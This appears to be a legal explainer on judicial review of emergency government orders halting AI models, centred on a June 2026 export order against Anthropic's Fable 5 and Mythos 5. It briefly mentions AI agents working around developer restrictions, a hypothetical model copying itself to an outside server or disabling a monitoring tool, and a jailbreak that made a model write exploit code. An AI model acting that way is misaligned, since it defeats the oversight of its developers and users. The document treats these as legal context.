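# Court Review of Emergency AI Halts When the Feared Harm Has Never Occurred

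## What an emergency AI halt is and what a reviewing court does

An emergency AI halt is a binding government order to immediately stop training, running, releasing or giving access to an AI model, before the ordinary procedure is complete. Courts can usually review such an order, though US export control law allows much less review than most statutes do. Legislatures often authorise officials to act on a risk before anyone is harmed, so an order can be valid even if the feared catastrophe has never happened. The outcome depends on the wording of the statute, the evidence the agency had when it acted, and the kind of danger it claimed.

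The nearest real example is the export order of June 2026 that led Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline. Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not sue, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It did go to court over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. That designation did not halt any model, but it raises the same question of how far a judge should trust the government's prediction of danger.

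### The danger behind the order

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. A misaligned model may still be under control, because its operators may notice the problem and switch it off. The difference matters in law because a statute may cover only one of them.

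Both are, at catastrophic scale, unobserved risks: dangers that officials infer from theory, tests or analogy, with no past case of the feared harm. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the oversight of the most powerful AI models, shows how a legislature might write such a danger into law. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

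- The model gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition does not require an earlier disaster. It also does not include misalignment, so an agency with evidence only of unintended aims would still have to connect those aims to one of the listed events.

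Smaller incidents have happened. AI agents have worked around restrictions set by their developers, and users have talked models past their safeguards. The bill has a separate term for such events, "critical safety incident", which includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), loss of control of the model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. A loss of control counts under the bill even if it hurts nobody, whereas California's frontier AI law counts one only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found the same general contrast between the state laws and another federal draft, which did not require actual harm.

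In a lawsuit over a halt, the government would offer the smaller incidents as early signs of a larger one. The developer would reply that people noticed and contained those incidents. A judge can accept that every incident happened and still doubt the inference that a catastrophe could follow, and most of the argument would probably be about that inference.

### What the court examines

In judicial review, a court examines whether an official act was lawful, not whether it was wise. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs most judicial review in the United States. Suppose the Commerce Department orders a developer to switch off a model after government testers report that it tried to copy itself to an outside server.

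The developer is the obvious plaintiff, but others may try to sue too, because the 1946 act allows suits by people adversely affected by an agency's action, and a halt affects many people outside the company that receives it. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the June export order after its Canadian teams lost access to Anthropic's models, according to HSF Kramer. The defendant is the agency or its head. A plaintiff under the act can ask the court to lift the order but cannot ask for money to cover lost sales.

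The court then turns to the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency had before it when it decided. There is normally no jury, no testimony from competing experts, and no new testing of the model. If the testers' report was two pages long, the judge assesses the order on those two pages and whatever else was in the file. The agency cannot justify a weak order with better tests run the following month, and the developer normally cannot defeat a sound one with data it never submitted. Emergency orders are harder for the government to defend because officials in a hurry tend to leave a thin file. In June, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

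Courts usually review the record under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, checking whether the agency considered the relevant matters and gave reasons that fit its evidence. The Supreme Court set out the standard version of the test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a case about the withdrawal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. An agency fails if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, overlooks an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise.

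In the imagined case, the Commerce Department could well lose if the testers had instructed the model to copy itself and the order left that out. It could also lose if the developer had already offered to cut the model's internet access and officials never considered whether that would be enough. The court would probably uphold the order if two groups of experts had read the same test results differently and the department had explained why it sided with the more worried group.

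That last outcome reflects deference, the weight a court gives to an agency's judgment because of its expertise or responsibility. Judges do not rerun the tests or ask whether they would have issued the order themselves. But deference depends on the agency having exercised some judgment and explained its reasoning, so a court cannot defer to a bare statement that a model is dangerous.

At the end of the case, and in one instance before it, the court has several options:

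- It can uphold the order, and the halt continues.
- It can set the order aside. The agency may issue a new one if it can find lawful grounds.
- It can send the matter back to the agency for better reasons. Sometimes the order stays in force in the meantime. The federal appeals court in Washington weighs how serious the defect is against the disruption that cancelling the order would cause, a balance that could favour the government where the feared harm is very large.
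- It can suspend the order while the case is still going on, which lawyers call a stay. For a model that a newer one will replace within months, the ruling on a stay may matter more to the developer than the final judgment.

### Who decides what the statute means

Until 2024, US courts deferred to agencies on some questions of law as well as on questions of fact. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may give weight to the agency's view, particularly if the agency has held it consistently since the statute was new, but they need not follow it.

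*Loper Bright* changed little about how courts review an agency's facts and forecasts. The Court noted that the 1946 act still calls for deferential review of an agency's factfinding and policy choices. It also accepted that Congress may give an agency discretion, in which case the judge determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, the Court repeated that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictive or scientific judgments.

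The FRONTIER Act shows how the split would work for a halt. The bill would permit an emergency order against a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, "present" describes the risk and not the harm, so a model with a material chance of causing a disaster several years from now might already qualify. A developer would argue that "imminent" has to add something. A judge would settle that disagreement without deferring to the Commerce Department. Whether a particular model carries such a risk is a matter of evidence and prediction, and the judge would give the department considerable latitude on that question.

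Technical findings are not always easy to separate from questions about what the words mean. Suppose a model disables a monitoring tool for a few minutes and then carries on with its task. The government would call whether the model "evaded control" a technical finding, because courts tend to defer on those, while the developer would call it a question of meaning. The same dispute could arise under the bill, which makes "loss of control" a critical safety incident without defining the phrase.

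### Powers that could support a halt

As of early December 2026, the United States has no statute in force that Congress wrote specifically to halt a dangerous AI model. The Commerce Department has used export control law, mainly through the is-informed letter, in which it tells one company that it now needs an export licence. The letter does not explicitly order a shutdown, but it can have that effect if the company cannot separate the users it may serve from those it may not.

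Congress has several proposals before it, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most developed: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to a news release on Targeted News Service. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the emergency power in the original FRONTIER Act. The table gives the July terms, which Trahan has since revised.

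| Power | Status | Trigger | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export control law | In force | The Commerce Department tells a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to a restricted use or user | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these functions from the review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | The European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where "necessary and appropriate" | Article 101 gives the EU's Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over fines; the EU treaties govern challenges to other binding decisions |
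| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Bill, since revised | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk"; a preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order | Only in the federal district court in Washington, with appeal to the D.C. Circuit |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model | Hashim and colleagues do not describe a clause |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary may block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, and may issue emergency halting orders | Hashim and colleagues do not describe a clause |

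Export control is the only US power in the table that officials have used against a model, and Congress has removed it further from ordinary review than any of the others.

Under Article 93, the European Commission makes a request, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk, its evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The clause on restriction and recall does not repeat those words. EU courts would have to decide whether a similar standard applies there, using their own rules on precaution and proportionality.

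The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets out the most detailed procedure. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk was too imminent to allow it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing inside the agency, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

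These terms would give a judge much more to review than an is-informed letter does, because a written finding, a stated basis and a hearing all produce documents that the court can examine. But the time limits are short, and a 45-day order could expire before a court reached judgment.

The July version would also have made this procedure the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, the government would have faced the objection that its export order bypassed the procedure. HSF Kramer reports that the Commerce Department cited the possibility that Fable 5's safeguards could be overridden to generate cyber threats, and the bill lists help with cyber weapons among its dangers. The government would have had to argue that its concern was foreign access, or that the danger fell short of the bill's threshold.

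The MONITOR Act instead allows approval to be refused before release, which is part of an ordinary licensing procedure rather than an emergency halt, although the developer may feel little difference. The SAFE AI Act draft combines both approaches. Hashim and colleagues note that its emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to take effect. During that period, the Secretary could halt models before the government's own safety standards were in place, and a court would have fewer fixed criteria for judging the order.

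Another bill, from Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up only voluntary review, so it does not belong in the table. Developers may submit a "covered frontier model" to the government for up to 30 days before its planned release to trusted partners (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*). An earlier draft allowed 90 days. A classified benchmark determines which models are covered. The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so an agency that wanted to stop a release would need authority from another source. The accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight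 that Trump and six AI companies signed in September was also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The June review may not be fully voluntary in practice. The export order against Anthropic came ten days after it, even though Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model. HSF Kramer concludes that the threat of sudden export controls now makes it risky for a developer to stay out. Hashim and colleagues go further and describe the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. Such informal pressure is hard to challenge in court because a company that delays a release at an official's request has no order to contest.

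State law does not supply the missing power to halt a model. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mainly require developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state can seek penalties from those that do not. California's act gives no official the power to order a model offline, and the main duties in the New York and Illinois laws do not create that power either. A state attorney general who feared harm from a particular model would have to find a violation of one of these laws or a more general law to sue under.

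## Whether a court can hear the challenge at all

A challenger has to show that the court may hear the case before a judge weighs the evidence for a halt. Export control law makes this difficult, and the June 2026 order made it harder by lasting only 18 days.

### The June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

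The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, in any country, access to either model, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

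Commerce had often sent such letters before, mainly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the breadth of this order was unprecedented.

The government acted after learning of a report from Amazon. Researchers there had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

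The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company later reported that every model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

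Both accounts could be partly right. Code that exploits a flaw may be useful in an attack even if a weaker model can write it. In both accounts, the danger was people misusing the model rather than losing control of it.

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that an annex to his letter listed the organisations that no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 stayed offline. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

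Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

### The legal grounds in the letter

Lutnick cited two sources of authority, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

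- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or use in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

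Neither fits the order well. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the regulation covers a defined set of countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere and did not explain which military-intelligence use the models would serve. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but they found no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement on that basis.

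Section 4817 also raises a procedural problem. In a 2026 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they read the section as requiring before the department controls a new technology. They also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and the criteria for lifting the order.

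A judge applying the arbitrary-and-capricious test would ask much the same questions. A ban on Canadian programmers would be hard to defend under that test if the only justification in the file were a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence.

### The bar in export law

Congress has largely removed that test from export control cases. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a), functions exercised under the export control act "shall not be subject to" the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act on rulemaking, agency hearings and judicial review. The two exceptions concern the procedure for imposing civil penalties, so neither covers an is-informed letter.

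The bar dates back at least to the previous statute, from 1979. Under it, courts could review civil penalties and order the department to decide a delayed licence application, but could not review a licence denial or a product's classification. In *Judicial Review of Export Control Determinations*, Pinkert and Blanford (2001) counted only a handful of appeals to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. They also reported the usual argument against more review, that it would cause delay and uncertainty and make it harder to respond to changing security needs.

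A developer could argue that the bar does not apply because an order the act does not authorise is not a function exercised "under" the act. Courts in Washington would probably reject this argument. In two cases in 2022, companies argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export control act, and the D.C. Circuit still applied the much narrower test described below.

The developer could also ignore the letter and contest it when the government sought a penalty. It would then get a hearing, but only by risking prosecution.

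### What ultra vires review leaves

A challenger can also get into court without the 1946 act, through ultra vires review, which allows a court to decide whether an official plainly exceeded the powers granted by law. This review survives from the period before the act, when judges had long been stopping unlawful official acts.

Millett (2022) explained the conditions in the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*. Congress must not have expressly barred all judicial review, and the plaintiff must have no other procedure for raising the claim. The agency must also have plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

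The export control act rules out review under the 1946 act but mentions no other kind, so the requirement about express bars is met. A developer with no other route to court would also meet the requirement about alternatives. Showing a plain violation is harder, because an ordinary mistake about the law or the facts is not enough. Millett repeated an earlier description of this kind of claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass".

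FedEx paid $500,000 to settle 53 alleged violations over shipments of aircraft parts, then sued, arguing that Commerce could not penalise a courier for unknowingly assisting an illegal export. It also argued that it should face an easier test because Congress had removed only one kind of review. The court rejected both arguments.

Eleven days later, the same court decided a case about a spinning mill in Xinjiang. Commerce had put the mill on its list of restricted foreign companies because of forced labour. The owners pointed out that the provision creating the list mentions threats such as weapons and terrorism but not human rights. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, Katsas (2022) upheld the lower court's refusal to suspend the listing, relying on a catch-all clause that lets the Secretary take "any other action" necessary to carry out the act unless the law otherwise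 prohibits it.

Several parts of that decision would hurt an AI developer. Katsas gave the government extra deference because the case involved national security and foreign policy. He also doubted that ultra vires review covers an agency's breach of its own regulations. If he was right, even an obvious mismatch between a worldwide ban and a regulation about particular countries might not help in court. The missing notice process is a more promising argument if the members of Congress have read section 4817 correctly, because the department would then have skipped a step required by statute.

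Both decisions came before *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference. That change does not by itself relax the test, because the judges had described ultra vires review as stricter on challengers than *Chevron* was, though a challenger could argue that courts should now be less willing to accept the government's reading of the act. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), a dispute about storing nuclear waste, the Supreme Court endorsed the narrow version of ultra vires review and quoted the same football comparison.

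### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The strongest objection to the June order is that Anthropic was not exporting anything. A user abroad sends text to the company's servers and receives text back, but the model's weights stay on the servers.

The export regulations cover some disclosures inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country. According to Harvard Law Review, answering a prompt is probably not such a release, because the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count. The user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

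The department has also contradicted the position its letter implies. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control so long as no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown reports that companies widely rely on those opinions and that they are still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power.

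The government has some answers:

- **Copying through use.** A rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's response is that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the regulations still do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export.
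- **Dangerous answers.** Rozenshtein suggests that some outputs could themselves be controlled technology, if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item such as software for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such items.
- **The weights.** These are the clearest example of controlled technology. A restriction on weights would affect foreign employees who handle them, but not ordinary customers.

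The customers would probably win this argument under ordinary review, where the court decides for itself what "export" means, but probably lose it under ultra vires review. In the Xinjiang case, the owners also relied on a pending bill that would have expressly given Commerce the disputed power, and Katsas held that an unenacted bill could not create a clear prohibition. The advisory opinions are even weaker support because they are only the department's own advice.

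The customers' best remaining argument, which a judge could accept, is that Congress gave Commerce power over exports and transfers, so the act does not cover a service that is neither. But the government has a respectable argument that access can transfer technology through distillation, and that may be enough. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export law, so no earlier decision is directly on point.

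### Constitutional claims

A statute that limits ordinary review does not necessarily bar a constitutional claim. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a dismissed CIA employee could bring constitutional claims even though the law left dismissals to the director's discretion, because Congress had not clearly ruled those claims out. The export control act does not mention constitutional claims either.

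A developer could claim that the government denied it due process by giving it no fair chance to respond, or that officials were retaliating against it for its views. The retaliation claim concerns the officials' motives, so a court might decide it without settling how dangerous the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. He also noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic, which was already contesting its supply-chain designation in court. Those facts would support a retaliation claim but would not prove it, since Hegseth did not sign the letter.

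A developer cannot turn its argument about the meaning of "export" into a constitutional claim simply by relabelling it, because the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. FedEx also claimed that the department's penalty rule violated due process, but the trial judge rejected that claim under the constitutional test most lenient to the government, and FedEx did not appeal that ruling. Constitutional claims would be harder still for a customer based abroad, because foreign organisations operating outside the United States generally cannot invoke the First Amendment.

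### Final orders and requests

Under the 1946 act, courts normally review only final agency action, meaning that the agency has finished making its decision and the decision has legal consequences. The June letter would probably have qualified. It took effect at once, carried penalties, and was to remain in force until the department revised or rescinded it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

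The government could reply that the controls were interim and that Anthropic could still apply for a licence. The Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Environmental Protection Agency ordered an Idaho couple to restore wetland on their building plot and invited them to discuss the order. The Court held that they could sue immediately because the order already imposed duties on them and exposed them to penalties.

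Finality should matter less in an ultra vires case. Katsas noted that the leading decision, *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), concerned an order that was not final. A judge might still want the developer to try the licensing process first, especially if the department promised a quick answer.

An official request is harder to challenge in court than an order. On the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners after the government asked it to limit the model's release. OpenAI could legally have refused, so a court would have struggled to find any final action to review, even though customers outside the list were no better off than Fable 5's users.

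### Who can sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Anthropic plainly had standing, since the order prevented it from selling its two most capable models. It negotiated instead of suing, and told the press that it was grateful for the administration's "ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may well do the same, which leaves its customers to sue.

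Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington (No. 1:26-cv-02225). According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company is based in San Jose and makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and its Canadian developers had lost access to the models. Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and to block its enforcement in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the export control act, the 1946 act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law the president uses for sanctions.

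Legion appears to have standing. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The government might argue that Anthropic, not Commerce, cut off Legion's access. That argument is weak for the Canadian developers, because the order forbade Anthropic to serve them without a licence.

A company with only American staff would have a slightly harder case, since the order allowed Anthropic to keep serving it. But the general shutdown was a predictable result of the order, because Anthropic had no other practical way to obey it. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the approval of vehicle emission rules that directly bound only carmakers. Anthropic had also said it wanted to restore access as soon as possible, so a court could expect a ruling against the order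 to help the company.

Standing does not give a customer access to the developer's evidence, though. Legion could prove what it had lost, but it would have known much less than Anthropic about the jailbreak.

### When the order ends first

Legion sued on the eleventh day of the order, asking the court to cancel it and stop its enforcement. The order ended a week later, on 30 June, and a federal court cannot rule on a dispute that is no longer live. HSF Kramer, whose account covers events up to the end of the controls, described the suit as recently filed and reported no ruling.

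The plaintiff could try to use the exception for acts that are capable of repetition but evade review. The act must be too short for the courts to decide a case about it in time, and the same plaintiff must have a reasonable expectation of facing it again. The halt would meet the first requirement, because the Supreme Court treated even two years as too short in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016).

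The expectation of another order is harder to establish. Legion would need to show that Commerce was reasonably likely to restrict another model Legion depended on, in a way that again excluded its Canadian staff. The government could point to the new classifier and to Anthropic's promise of earlier access for official testers. Legion could answer that the department had never given up the power it claimed, and that Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks. Anthropic would have had a stronger argument here because it regularly releases new models, any of which might prompt another letter.

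Legion's better argument may be that the government cannot end a case simply by stopping what it was doing. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken a man off the No Fly List and declared that they would not put him back on it based on the information they then had. The Supreme Court let his case continue because the government had the burden of showing that it would not do the same thing again, and the declaration did not show that. Commerce would say that it withdrew the order because Anthropic had fixed the flaw, not to escape a lawsuit, but that reason does not rule out another order after the next jailbreak.

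The 45-day provisional orders in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have the same problem, but a developer would have a much better chance of getting a ruling on a final order that the Secretary kept renewing.

### When a citizen wants a halt

Someone who wants the government to stop a model they think is dangerous has a much harder task than the developer. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a use it had never approved as safe and effective. The agency refused, and they sued.

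The Supreme Court held that courts presumptively cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. It reasoned that an agency knows better than a judge where to use its resources and whether it is likely to succeed. The Court added that an agency generally does not coerce anyone when it declines to act, so people have less need of a court's protection.

A challenger can overcome the presumption if Congress has set guidelines for when the agency must act. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary to suspend a model but not require it. A citizen would have a stronger claim under a statute that required a halt once officials had made a particular finding, but the duty might never arise if officials did not make the finding. The Supreme Court also left open whether the presumption applies when an agency adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its responsibilities.

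A request for a general safety rule may fare better in court than a request to halt one model. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars and found the agency's reasons inadequate. But a successful petitioner would usually win only a new agency decision, perhaps years later.

The citizen also needs standing, which is hard to show when the feared catastrophe has never happened. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their calls with people abroad. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The feared interception did not meet that test because it depended on a chain of guesses about what officials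 and judges would do. The Court also held that the plaintiffs could not create standing by spending money to guard against it.

In a footnote in *Clapper*, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and courts have since treated this as an alternative test. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court confirmed that a person may seek an order preventing a future harm if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". These cases leave a little room for a plaintiff who fears an AI catastrophe. The plaintiff would have to persuade a judge that the model might escape control, that its developer would fail to stop it, and that the result would probably harm the plaintiff. In 2010, the Ninth Circuit dismissed a suit over a particle collider because the feared disaster was too speculative.

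A small probability of harm can be enough for standing if someone can calculate it. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit considered a rule allowing continued use of a chemical that damages the ozone layer. Scientists estimated the added lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer at about one in 200,000 per person, based on what they knew about ultraviolet light and skin cancer. That implied two to four cases among the environmental group's roughly half a million members, and the court accepted the group's standing. An estimate of the risk of losing control of an AI system would have to rest on disputed forecasts and indirect test results.

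A court may also question whether a halt would help, because stopping one developer may barely change the risk if several have similar models. *Massachusetts v. EPA* gives the plaintiff some support, because the Supreme Court accepted that partly reducing a global danger could be enough for standing. But the plaintiff in that case was a state already losing coastline, and the Court said that a state deserved special consideration. A private citizen worried about a future model would have neither advantage. Congress could give citizens an express right to sue for a halt, but they would still need standing, because the Constitution requires it.

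## What "imminent" means in laws written for other dangers

A citizen who sues over a feared catastrophe usually has to show that an injury is close, whereas an official using an emergency power usually has to show that a danger exists now, even if the injury comes years later. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about petroleum in the soil under a restaurant site. The waste law applied to an "imminent and substantial endangerment", which the Court read to require a present threat, although people may feel its effects only later. KFC lost because it had finished the clean-up before it sued, so no threat remained.

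Courts have not applied a test of imminence to an AI model. If Congress let officials halt a model over an "imminent catastrophic risk", as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done, judges would probably look at how earlier courts read similar words in laws on pesticides, workplace poisons and industrial waste.

### The pesticide test

Under the federal pesticide act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) takes a product off the market permanently through a slow procedure called cancellation. In the meantime it may suspend the product to prevent an "imminent hazard".

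In December 1970 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, asked EPA to suspend aldrin and dieldrin, two insecticides that persist in the environment. High-dose tests of dieldrin on laboratory animals had raised concerns about cancer. EPA began the process of cancelling both insecticides but refused to suspend them in the meantime. It reasoned that farmers now put most of the chemicals into the ground, where they spread little, and that total use was falling.

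The group challenged the refusal. In *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1972), the D.C. Circuit accepted EPA's findings about the short-term danger because respectable scientists supported them, even though others disagreed. But the court warned the agency not to restrict "imminent hazard" to "a concept of crisis". It said a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the year or two that the ordinary procedure would realistically take was enough. The court sent the matter back because EPA had not explained what benefits might justify continued use.

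The court also quoted EPA's policy, under which the agency could declare an imminent hazard "at any point in a chain of events" that might end in harm, even if the final injury had not occurred.

If "harm" means illness, the court's formula and EPA's policy are hard to reconcile, because a cancer may appear decades after the exposure that caused it. In practice, EPA and the courts have judged imminence by the exposure. EPA's *Train Stops Manufacture of Heptachlor/Chlordane, Cites Imminent Cancer Risk* (1975) announced an end to most production of two other pesticides, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the suspension the following year. The government had to show that people would take in the chemicals before the hearings ended, but it did not have to prove that tumours would appear by then.

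The court's "year or two" was too short for aldrin and dieldrin. According to the D.C. Circuit's 1975 sequel, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. E.P.A.*, EPA again declined to suspend them in December 1972, and the cancellation hearings did not begin until August 1973. A year into those hearings, the agency moved to suspend because of new evidence. By then, more than three years had passed since its first notice of cancellation.

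Government testers say the model from the first section tried to copy itself to an outside server. Under the 1972 test, the government would need to show a substantial likelihood that the model would escape, or do something equally serious, before an ordinary proceeding could finish. It would not have to show that a catastrophe was days away.

Imminence is harder to show for an AI model than for an insecticide such as dieldrin. People were certainly being exposed to dieldrin, and scientists argued about its effect. When the feared harm is loss of control of a model, both the escape and any later injuries are uncertain.

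Pesticide law also helps the government because a pesticide needs a registration, a kind of licence, and its maker has to show that it is safe. According to ELR's summary of the heptachlor case, *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1976), once EPA has made an initial showing of hazard, the company bears the ultimate burden of proving safety. US developers do not currently need a licence to train or release a model, so a court would have less reason to put that burden on them. The MONITOR Act's approval scheme could change this.

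### Acting before a hearing

Even for a suspension, EPA must normally hold a quick hearing first if the manufacturer asks for one. It can skip the hearing if it finds an "emergency", a word the pesticide act does not define. The agency first used this power on 28 February 1979, to suspend most uses of the weedkillers 2,4,5-T and Silvex. Dow Chemical, the main manufacturer, sued six days later.

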